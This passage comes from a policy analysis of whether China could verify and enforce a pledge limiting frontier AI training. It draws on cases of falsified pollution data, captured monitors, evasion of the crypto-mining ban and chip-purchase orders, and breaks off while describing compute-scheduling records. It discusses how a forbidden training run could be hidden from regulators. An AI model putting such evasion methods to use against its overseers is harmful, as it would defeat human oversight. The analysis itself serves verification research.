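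City environment bureaus used to collect air-pollution readings themselves and send them to the central government, which didn't check them. Between 2012 and 2014, Beijing switched the stations to automatic, real-time reporting. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The instruments for PM10, a measure of airborne dust, stayed the same, and satellites detected no sudden change in the air. Yet reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average level afterwards, so officials had been under-reporting pollution. Of the 74 cities the economists could test individually, 33 showed clear signs of under-reporting, and it was worse in poorer and dirtier cities.

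After monitoring was automated, some officials tampered with the sensors instead. Police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials in October 2016 for stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors, according to Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Factories also altered their own monitors, sometimes clumsily. A porcelain maker in Henan reported negative sulphur dioxide emissions.

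Beijing eventually bypassed the provinces. The six regional supervision centres it tried in 2008 lacked the authority to do much, but the inspection teams it created in 2015 reported to the central leadership, took complaints directly from the public and could question provincial leaders. By the end of 2017 they had visited every mainland province, and the authorities had disciplined more than 18,000 officials.

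China Daily reported that the inspectors in Hunan found a city and a county government had issued false documents to get Xiangtan Soda, a leading local company, through an environmental assessment. The company's monitoring equipment didn't work. Local bureaus had also failed to punish mines and smelters belonging to China Minmetals for dozens of problems since 2013, and the companies refused to fix them even though the central government owns Minmetals.

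The environment ministry ran a separate inspection drive around the capital, with 5,600 inspectors in 28 cities. It publicly blamed officials in Langfang, a city in Hebei, for ignoring a severe pollution warning, according to Davies and Westgate (2017). It's less clear how many companies were cheating. Caixin reported that over 3,100 of 8,500 companies had altered their data. China Development Brief's *Inspections uncover slew of polluting companies in Northern China* (2017) made a weaker claim that is probably right, which is that more than 3,000 had "some sort of issue", including problems with their emergency plans.

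The campaign did clean the air. Fine-particle pollution in the capital fell by 35.6% between 2013 and 2017, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2020), and Greenstone and his colleagues found a downward trend in satellite data, which local officials can't alter. But officials in many of the largest cities were still misreporting in 2015–17, according to *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, which compared official readings with those of American diplomatic missions. Years later, police were still arresting people in Hebei's steel industry for faking emissions data (Sixth Tone, *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data*).

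Even independent monitors didn't solve the problem. In 2016 Beijing took pollution monitoring stations away from city governments and paid six private companies to run them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving other contracts to whichever company ran their stations. The chance of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The rise came from cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion. After a city signed one of these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings didn't, and officials took less action against polluters near the stations. Fisman and his colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of any improvement from the reform in the cities that gave these contracts.

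An AI pledge could have the same problem if China hired auditors to check data centres. At a minimum, the pledge would need to bar those auditors from doing other business with the local government. Satellites and foreign diplomats provided smog readings that local officials didn't control, but nothing equivalent yet exists for the programs running inside a data centre.

### Enforcement in bursts

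Beijing often makes up for weak routine enforcement with short, intense campaigns, which get quick results that may not last. During one-month visits by central inspectors in 2016 and 2017, sulphur dioxide levels at coal power plants were 25–52% lower than at plants in cities still waiting for a visit. They rebounded by 54–62% after the inspectors left. Many plants had probably run their filtering equipment harder only for that month. The rebound was faster at plants answerable to the central government than at those answerable to local governments. However, *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* found some lasting improvements in PM10 and sulphur dioxide.

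Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks that technology regulation follows a similar pattern because regulators take their cues from the top. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, she explained it roughly like this:

1. While the leaders' wishes are unclear, regulators do very little, because a strict decision might contradict them.
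2. Once the leaders signal that they want tougher rules, agencies compete to show loyalty and go too far.
3. News of the damage travels slowly up the hierarchy, and officials lose or distort much of it on the way.
4. By the time the leaders understand what has happened, the damage is serious, and they reverse course abruptly.

Her main example is the crackdown on technology companies, which lasted about 18 months before Beijing eased off in early 2022. Yan reported in *Thousands of polluters in northern China fake emissions data, resist checks* that the environment ministry made a similar complaint about smog, saying many local governments "don't act, or act blindly".

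AI regulation shows signs of the same pattern. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the newsletter AI Safety in China, described enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry in 2025 as campaign-style and "selective and uneven". The CAC's annual Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaign targeted deepfakes, fraud and disinformation in 2026, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). Officials can find those by checking what people post online, but such checks would not reveal a secret training run.

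Enforcement in bursts would work poorly for a restraint pledge, because a forbidden run on 10,000 H100e might take only about a month, and a company could finish it between enforcement drives. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing's control over AI follows a longer cycle, tightening when Beijing feels technologically strong and loosening when it feels behind or the economy is weak. If they are right, Beijing would be most tempted to relax enforcement when its companies had the most to gain from breaking the pledge.

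### Pinduoduo's hidden team

Beijing also can't rely on companies to police themselves. In 2020 the shopping company Pinduoduo set up a team of about 100 engineers and product managers to find and exploit weaknesses in Android phones, according to employees who spoke to CNN. The company's app could then collect data about rival apps, read private messages and make itself hard to remove. The team at first targeted people in small towns and rural areas and avoided users in Beijing and Shanghai to keep from being discovered.

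The scheme ran until early 2023, when Chinese security researchers described the malware and Google suspended the app from its store. Pinduoduo denied that its app was malicious. Nobody inside the company had stopped the work, and its oversight bodies had little independence or technical skill. MIIT regularly published lists of apps that violated users' privacy, but CNN found that Pinduoduo had not appeared on them.

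A forbidden training run would be harder to hide in one respect, because it needs a large cluster and a lot of power. But the researchers caught Pinduoduo by taking apart an app that anyone could download, and they couldn't do the same with a forbidden model that a company kept to itself.

Chinese AI companies have also neglected voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers from several countries promised to explain how they would manage severe risks. None of the Chinese signatories had done so, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though compliance was patchy worldwide. This is weak evidence about a restraint pledge, because Beijing hadn't ordered the companies to comply.

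### Cities with a stake in AI

Local governments would have mixed motives in policing an AI pledge because they promote the industry and often own part of it. Z.ai's investors, for instance, include funds from three cities. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese state is less committed to strict rules because it invests in AI companies, supplies them and buys from them as well as regulating them. Local governments have also co-founded some labs. Zhejiang's provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, so provincial officials who inspected it would be inspecting their own government's project.

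Local AI laws have the same bias. In 2022 Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted rules that require an assessment of high-risk AI before its release but include no criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk. Zhang thinks that such provisions are often formalities and that the cities mainly want to attract developers.

Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, shows how close companies' ties to local government can be. Provincial, city and district governments have supported the city's technology companies for decades, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025), a collection from a Washington think tank critical of the Party. DeepSeek and its parent fund are based in a heavily subsidised innovation corridor in the west of the city. The fund also has national "high-tech enterprise" status, which normally cuts a company's income tax rate from 25% to 15%.

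In 2019 Zhejiang became the first province to adopt a "chain leader" system, in which senior officials work closely with the heads of industry associations to manage a supply chain. The Jamestown Foundation sees this as a way to extend party-state control. The system probably also gives companies a senior official who will speak up for them.

None of this proves that Hangzhou officials would hide a breach by DeepSeek. They don't control the company, since Liang casts nearly all the votes. But DeepSeek's success has brought Hangzhou prestige and investment, and the city would lose some of both if Beijing shut down the company's biggest project.

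Poorer regions have a different reason not to scrutinise AI companies. Guizhou, in the south-west, has made data centres a large part of its plans for growth, and Liaoning, in the north-east, aims for its AI industry to reach 100 billion yuan by 2027. Singer and Sheehan describe local governments and state-owned companies rushing into AI projects despite heavy debts. A city that has borrowed to build a data centre needs paying customers, so it has little reason to ask what they are training.

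### Regulators with divided powers

No single ministry could enforce a compute ceiling with its current powers, because the CAC deals with models while MIIT and the NDRC deal with data centres. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) also plays a large part in research ethics rules. If a company in Shanghai trained a forbidden model on rented machines in Guizhou, each agency might know something about the company or the data centre without knowing about the model.

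The ministries also want different things. Zhang sees MOST, MIIT and the NDRC as a counterweight to the CAC, because all three want faster AI development. Their influence was visible in the 2023 measures on generative AI. The CAC's draft that April would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected in public, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. By July, six more agencies had signed the measures, with the NDRC listed second, and the requirements were much softer. The final text also exempted models that companies don't offer to the public in China.

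That exemption is now the biggest gap that a restraint pledge would have to close. Officials and companies secured it by persuading the CAC to accept weaker rules, and rules to carry out a pledge would probably have to get through the same process. Lee's account of the H200 dispute suggests that such contests still happen.

The exemption covers a lot of models. Zhang notes that Robin Li of Baidu counted 238 large language models in China by January 2024, of which the CAC had approved only about 40. Most of the other 200 or so were presumably legal without approval, because their owners used them internally or sold them only to other businesses.

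### Leaky pledges and leaky secrets

If this account is right, Beijing could sign a pledge sincerely and still see it broken. Suppose 30 cities have clusters large enough for a breach, and in each one there is a 5% chance per year that officials help a company to hide one. The chance that it happens somewhere is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%.

The numbers are invented, but one protected company is enough to break a national promise. If the United States found the cluster, it would be as unsure of Beijing's role as it was over the ring magnets. A workable pledge would therefore need a procedure for breaches that neither government ordered, such as a deadline for shutting the cluster down and letting inspectors see the records, so that one disobedient company doesn't bring down the whole agreement.

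Fragmentation should also make a large secret project harder. Officials would need chips from companies that want to keep them, electricity from the grid, a site from a city and engineers from several laboratories. Suppose ten organisations have to cooperate, and each has a 5% chance of badly delaying the project or exposing it. The chance that none of them does either is then only about 60%.

But the evidence for this second effect is much weaker. Officials in Xi'an and Xiangtan hid information from Beijing because it helped them, and nothing in the smog campaign suggests they would pass secrets to foreigners. A city chosen for a secret AI project would get money and the leadership's favour, so its officials would have reason to keep quiet. Rivalry between ministries might make the project slower and more expensive, and leave more documents for a foreign intelligence agency to steal. A small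 project inside one army laboratory would avoid most of these problems.

### When something becomes a top priority

The usual reply is that Beijing tolerates disobedience only on matters it doesn't care much about. When an issue becomes a top priority, the leadership can send its own inspectors, punish local officials and override the ministries. It did this with smog after 2015 and with cryptocurrency mining, which it banned in 2021. Zhang's account partly supports this reply, since she expects regulators to do too much once the leaders make their wishes clear.

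Defenders of this reply can also point to DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan see the reported restrictions on its staff and investors as a sign that the central government increasingly views AI as a national-security issue, and officials in Zhejiang were quick to help. But those officials were protecting a local champion, which suited the province as well as Beijing. An order from Beijing to close DeepSeek's largest cluster would be a harder test.

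Leaders who make something a priority also need to know where to look. The smog inspectors at least knew where the factories were. Zhang considers a lack of accurate information one of the biggest weaknesses of authoritarian government, and the leaders can't correct a breach nobody has reported to them. They could order a national census of large computing clusters, but local officials would have to supply much of the data, at least at first.

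The leadership can also give only a few problems this much attention at once, and it might have to keep an AI pledge among them for decades. Smog stayed on the agenda partly because hundreds of millions of people were breathing it and could complain. Hardly anyone in China would notice a forbidden training run, so most of the pressure to keep looking would have to come from the treaty partner.

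## What happened when Beijing ordered technology companies to stop

Party control would help enforce a restraint pledge only if companies obey orders that cost them money. Since 2020 Beijing has made technology companies abandon a stock-market listing, drop exclusive contracts, switch off computers and cancel chip purchases. These cases show roughly how quickly companies comply and for how long.

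### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Ant Group, the financial affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded both companies, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Four regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any before it.

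The speech probably wasn't the only reason. Matthew Johnson's Hoover Institution essay *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (2023) notes that regulators had reportedly begun an antitrust investigation of Alibaba in July, and that the State Council had written new rules for financial conglomerates in September.

Ant could not disobey the suspension, because a company can't list without the exchange, so the orders that followed were a better test of whether it would comply. In December 2020 regulators told Ant to reorganise its lending, insurance and investment businesses, and the work took more than two years. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from over half to about 6%. That July the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan ($985 million) and said the company had fixed most of its problems. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a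 price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of what it would have been worth at the 2020 listing price.

Alibaba's case was more ordinary. The market regulator announced its investigation on 24 December 2020, and on 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for punishing merchants who also sold on rival sites. The regulator told Alibaba to stop and to report on its progress for three years, and Alibaba accepted the decision the same day. Merchants and competitors would have complained if the practice had continued, so the regulator did not have to rely on Alibaba's word. In August 2024 the regulator announced that Alibaba's exclusive contracts had ended.

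Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, shows that a company may not comply when officials only hint. According to The Wall Street Journal, the CAC suggested that Didi delay its New York listing until it had checked its data security. Without an order to wait, Didi listed on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened a security review and barred Didi from signing up new users, and on 4 July it told app stores to remove the app. The stores complied almost at once, and anyone with a phone could confirm that the app was gone.

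Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, after its shares had lost more than 80% of their value. In July the CAC fined it 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023. An AI developer that remembers this might stop a training run after only a hint, though Didi had ignored a hint even after seeing what happened to Ant.

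### The easing of 2022

Beijing began to ease the crackdown while Didi's case was still open. On 16 March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting that promised to finish the "rectification" of the big internet platforms as soon as possible. In late April the Politburo called for an end to the campaign and for support for the platforms. China's economy grew by only 0.4% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier, and by 3% over the whole of 2022, against a target of about 5.5%. Covid lockdowns and a property slump caused much of the slowdown, but the crackdown also held back growth and was among the easiest causes to reverse.

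Johnson thinks the crackdown was part of a lasting effort by Xi to make private capital serve the Party, not a passing episode. In Johnson's account, discipline inspectors and other Party bodies mattered more in this effort than published law. One of the enforcers was Chen Yixin, now the minister of state security.

Beijing kept its specific orders in force but gave up the wider campaign when it became expensive. Ma did not regain control of Ant, and Didi did not regain its American listing. But regulators stopped announcing new penalties every few weeks, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting of leading entrepreneurs, along with DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. A restraint pledge would be more like the campaign, because officials would have to keep applying it to new models and new companies for years.

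### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a limit on AI training is China's 2021 ban on mining bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess the answers to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new coins. The computers use a lot of electricity, but they fit in an ordinary warehouse and can be moved to another by truck. Analysts measure mining capacity by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

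In May 2021 the State Council told provinces to prepare to end cryptocurrency mining, and in June Qinghai was among the first to shut its mines, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*. Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. Beijing had little reason to hesitate, since mining used scarce electricity and helped people move money out of the country.

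The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June, which Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, took as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. This figure is reliable because anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how fast the network solves its puzzles, wherever the machines are, but AI training has no comparable public total.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at Cambridge University, estimates where mining machines are using data from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the coins. The pools report which countries their miners connect from. By this measure, China had 75.5% of the world's hashrate, the computing power used for mining, in September 2019. Its share had already fallen to about 46% in April 2021, before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole fall. It was zero in July and August 2021, then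 22.3% in September and 21.1% in January 2022 (*Bitcoin mining*, 2022).

Taken literally, this would mean that Chinese miners switched everything off for two months and then rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a few weeks. The researchers doubt that anyone could find or build so many hidden sites that quickly. They think many miners never stopped and used proxy servers to appear to be abroad until they felt safer.

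Their own figures support this. Dividing a country's hashrate by its share gives the world total:

- August 2021, from the American figures: 42.74 ÷ 0.354 ≈ 121 EH/s
- September 2021, from the Chinese figures: 30.47 ÷ 0.2229 ≈ 137 EH/s

China's measured hashrate rose by 30 EH/s in a month when the world's rose by only 16 EH/s. The measured hashrate of all other countries combined must therefore have fallen by about 14 EH/s, even though mining in America was growing quickly. Most likely, these 14 EH/s came from Chinese machines that had seemed to be in other countries. If so, China's true share in August was around 12%. Ireland and Germany together accounted for another 9% that month, which is suspicious because Rauchs found little or no evidence of real mining growth in either country.

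The September figure has weaknesses too. The pools in the sample cover only 32–38% of the world's hashrate, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*. They may therefore have an unusually large number of Chinese customers. But suppose the pools outside the sample had no Chinese miners at all. The sample covered about 33% of the world's hashrate in January 2022, so China's share would still have been

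0.211 × 0.33 ≈ 7%.

A lot of illegal computing was still running seven months after the national ban. China's measured hashrate rose from about 30 to 40 EH/s between September and January, and its share fell slightly only because the world total grew faster.

The ban did not hold later either. By the end of October 2025, China had 14% of the world's bitcoin mining according to the data company Hashrate Index, and 15–20% according to another company, CryptoQuant, Reuters reported (GulfBase, 2025). The report also gave figures from Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, whose share of revenue from China rose from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024. Miners told Reuters that they went wherever power was cheap, such as Xinjiang. Someone at a machine maker said that indebted local governments had built too many data centres and had spare computing power and electricity. Selling mining machines is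 still legal in China, which probably made enforcement harder.

The amount of power involved is large. The whole network ran at roughly 1,000 EH/s in late 2025, and a typical machine used about 20 joules for every trillion guesses. A 14% share therefore needs about

140 × 10^18 × 20 × 10^−12 = 2.8 billion watts,

or 2.8 gigawatts. That is more than 200 times what a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws.

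Officials sometimes helped cryptocurrency miners hide. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, arranged subsidies and power for a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. He had city departments falsify reports and reclassify the company's electricity use to conceal the mining. The Party expelled him in November 2021, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Planning officials in Beijing would rely on the same sort of local records to find an undeclared AI cluster.

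AI training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining in some ways. Miners can spread their machines across small sites, as many did after the ban, sometimes using off-grid electricity. A large training run usually has to stay on one site, and officials would have only about a dozen companies to watch, whereas many miners are anonymous. The ban is therefore a poor guide to how Alibaba would respond to an order to stop training. It is more relevant to small data centres, where forbidden runs might be hidden once better algorithms let them use fewer chips.

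Some of the mining also left the country. The world's hashrate recovered about 20% over July and August 2021 as miners set up Chinese machines abroad, and by December it was almost back to its old level. Chinese AI companies already rent computing power overseas, so a pledge that covered only Chinese territory might push training runs to Malaysia or Kazakhstan.

### Orders not to buy Nvidia chips

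Beijing's instructions about chips applied directly to AI developers. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed this chip to stay within American export limits. The companies then told their suppliers to stop all work on the chip, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

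Early reports made the order sound broader than it was. The Financial Times, which broke the story, first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Companies may also have lost little by obeying the order. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips, but Reuters had just reported that demand among big Chinese companies was lukewarm.

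The H200 is a better test because the companies badly wanted it. Trump approved sales in December 2025, and by May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers. Each purchase also needed approval from the NDRC, which withheld it. Nvidia's finance chief said in May that the H200 had brought in no revenue from China. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

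So Chinese companies went without these chips for more than seven months while they were short of compute. Outsiders can be fairly sure of this because the seller was American and had to account for its sales to shareholders and the US government. They can't be as sure that the companies didn't get compute by other routes, because the B300 servers on China's grey market never appeared in Nvidia's reported sales to China, and companies could also rent chips abroad.

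Beijing then gave way in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

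By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. That was about a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Regulators wanted most of the rest to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so either company's chips could reach the hypothetical ceiling of 10^25 calculations in about a month.

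The purchase limits show that Beijing can make its leading AI companies accept a hardware shortage. Nobody reported that Alibaba or ByteDance openly defied the NDRC. The government itself changed course when the shortage began to hurt Chinese AI.

The CAC gave the September order privately, but within days three people had described it to the Financial Times. It seems hard for Beijing to send a confidential instruction to several commercial companies without foreign reporters hearing of it. A forbidden project might be easier to hide, though, because it could involve a single laboratory with vetted staff. It is also unknown how many other instructions never leaked.

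### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

In 2026 Beijing turned its attention from what AI companies buy to what they release. In early summer the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national-security offence and limiting who can invest in AI start-ups. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, officials had not decided whether or when to impose limits. The meetings were therefore consultations, and the companies had no order to obey.

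The same report describes firmer steps. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export rules. They acted partly because they feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, against China. That fear gives Beijing a reason to guard Chinese models and build stronger ones, but no reason to stop training.

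On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry then formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The proposal covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and is open for comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it to foreigners, even if the deal is already under way. They must name the recipient and the country, and describe the technology, its intended use and its expected price.

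The draft is much milder than its subject suggests:

- It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, Xinhua reported.
- It would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.
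- Companies that publish a model openly would get an automatic licence. Technology that is already public falls outside the rules.
- Foreigners could go on using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also notes. The restrictions would apply when a company installs such a model on computers abroad, though a company's own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.

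The ministry's spokesperson said it had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. That makes later compliance more likely, but it also gave companies a chance to remove whatever would have hurt them most.

DeepSeek and MiniMax finished registering within a week. On 22 October the CCTV-affiliated account wrote that both had obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Neither company had commented. This was quick, but registering required little of them and gave them official permission to continue what they were already doing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using their models.

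The ministries do not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so only the temporary registration is in force. In the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it chose to.

Like the CAC's registration of chatbots, the new register misses any model that a company doesn't release. Stricter export limits could make a pledge harder to check. Foreign researchers learn much of what they know about Chinese AI by downloading and testing the models, and they would lose that source if the best ones were no longer available abroad.

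### Visibility and national strength

Two features explain much of the difference between these cases: whether people outside the company could see if it had obeyed, and whether China's leaders thought the order made the country stronger or weaker. The second is partly a matter of judgement.

| Order | Could outsiders see compliance? | Effect on national strength, as Beijing probably saw it | Speed | Did it last? |
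|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt Ant's listing (2020) | Yes | Helped, by limiting financial risk and a private rival | Immediate | Yes |
| End Alibaba's exclusive contracts (2021) | Yes, through merchants and rivals | Helped competition | Months of investigation, then quick | Yes, according to the regulator |
| Remove Didi's app (2021) | Yes | Helped protect data | Days | Until January 2023, when Beijing relented |
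| Stop cryptocurrency mining (2021) | Only in part | Helped, by saving power and limiting capital flight | Weeks | No, much of it resumed in secret |
| Cancel RTX Pro 6000D orders (2025) | Yes, through suppliers | Helped Chinese chipmakers | Days | Unclear |
| Hold back H200 purchases (2025–26) | Yes for official sales, no for the grey market | Helped chipmakers but hurt AI developers | Immediate | Until July 2026, when Beijing relented |
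| Register before exporting models (2026) | Only through official announcements | Helped, by guarding technology | Days for two companies | Too early to tell |

Outsiders would struggle to check a ceiling on training, and China's leaders would probably think it weakened the country unless the United States accepted the same limit. None of the seven orders combined these two problems. The mining ban was hard to check, but Beijing had good reason to want it to work, and illegal mining still came back. The H200 restrictions hurt Chinese AI, and Beijing loosened them after about seven months even though the companies had complied.

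Beijing is not known to have ordered any Chinese company to stop training more capable models. The closest known order is the restriction on H200 chips, which Beijing imposed to help China's chip industry. It slowed training for some companies but did not limit what they could build. Companies may also have quietly ignored other orders, since a regulator has little reason to publicise its own failure.

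Given these cases, Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek would probably obey a direct order to stop a training run that officials knew about. The cases are much weaker evidence about what would happen if officials had to find the run themselves, or about how long Beijing would keep enforcing a limit while Chinese developers complained of falling behind.

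## State telecom companies and national computing centres

Officials could find a forbidden training run with little searching if it used state-owned machines, because the managers would answer to the Party and the operator would know which customer was using which chips. The same arrangement would help a government that wanted to break its pledge in secret. How much this matters depends on how much of China's AI compute the state owns and whether that compute could train an advanced model.

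### Who owns the machines

Chinese officials and companies measure AI compute in EFLOPS, or billion billion calculations per second. One EFLOPS equals roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100s at FP16, the numerical precision used for most official totals. China had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. That total has problems, but it is the only one available for calculating shares of China's compute.

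The three state telecom companies publish their own totals. The figures below come from The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026), China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and, for China Unicom, Tomás's *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending*. China Services Info covers state computing centres in *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* and *Xiamen's Siming Intelligent Computing Center joins national network* (2026).

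| Holder | Latest AI capacity | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Over 107 EFLOPS | How much it leases from others |
| China Telecom | Over 118.8 EFLOPS | How much belongs to other owners who use its platform |
| China Unicom | 45 EFLOPS | How much it owns |
| National supercomputing centres and network | One machine of about 11 EFLOPS, and one site with 60,000 Chinese AI chips | The total, and the speed of the 60,000 chips |
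| Local "intelligent computing" centres | One centre in Xiamen has over 2.2 EFLOPS | How many there are and who owns each |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu | No published totals | Nearly everything |

The telecom companies' totals add up to about 271 EFLOPS, or 12% of the national figure, but the companies own less than that. Yicai Global's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* reports that an earlier China Mobile total of 92.5 EFLOPS included leased machines. China Telecom's total covers "self-owned and accessed" compute, and in mid-2025 it owned only 43 of the 77 EFLOPS it counted. If that proportion still holds, it owns about 66 of its 118.8 EFLOPS.

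Local centres could add more than the telecom companies do. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that at least 150 new AI data centres were running in China by the end of 2024. If local governments owned 150 centres the size of the one in Xiamen, they would hold 330 EFLOPS, or 15% of the total. Some of that would also appear in China Mobile's figures, since the Xiamen centre is a joint project between the company and a district government. The state's share of AI compute inside China is therefore probably between a tenth and a third.

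That share may be falling. China Telecom's total grew by 54% in a year when the national total grew by 177%. Either private companies are building much faster than the state, or the ministry has begun to count machines it used to miss.

Chinese companies also use a lot of compute abroad. China Telecom's managers can't switch off a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia, for example. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e in total, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and that about 1 million of this is abroad. Counting the compute abroad would lower the state's share by about a third.

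Companies owned about 80% of AI supercomputer performance worldwide in 2025 and public bodies about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China may not look very different on that measure, but the paper classifies any company-owned machine as private, presumably including China Mobile's.

The telecom companies have more influence than their chips would give them, because they also own data centres and long-distance fibre. China Unicom alone has more than 1.1 million data-centre cabinets. Private cloud companies put their own servers in such data centres and rely on the telecom companies' fibre, so a telecom company could cut off many machines that it doesn't own.

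### East Data, West Computing

China's biggest cities have most of the customers for computing, but land and electricity there are expensive. In 2022 the government launched the "East Data, West Computing" programme to move data centres to western provinces with cheap renewable power. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that the programme now has eight national hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. AI training suits the west well because it doesn't require instant responses to users.

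By March 2026 the hubs held more than 80% of the country's AI compute, according to CGTN (2026). The hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou as well as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% has moved west.

The next stage is to link the data centres so that a customer in one province can rent machines in another. Officials often compare this to an electricity grid. Officially, it is meant to be a market. An NDRC spokesperson said in June that market forces would play a "decisive role", as Zhang Chenxu (2026) reported in China Daily.

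At least three national systems overlap, and each has a different sponsor:

- The National Data Administration, which comes under the NDRC, reports figures from a monitoring platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.
- MIIT is linking provincial trading platforms. Ten had joined by the summer of 2025, and the plan is to connect all 31 by 2028, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*.
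- The science ministry started a separate network for supercomputing in 2023. The site with 60,000 chips belongs to it.

An agency enforcing a compute ceiling would need data from all three, and their sponsors are ministries that already compete with one another.

### What a central scheduler could see and stop

The technical plan for MIIT's network shows what central scheduling might do for a regulator. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a research institute under MIIT, describes it in *智能算力服务研究报告*. A training run that went through such a system would leave a record at each step:

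1. The data-centre operator registers its machines, and each group gets an identifier that gives its location and type. Officials then know which sites have enough chips for a large run.
2. Software at the site reports how busy the machines are. Officials could notice when thousands of chips go to full load and stay there.
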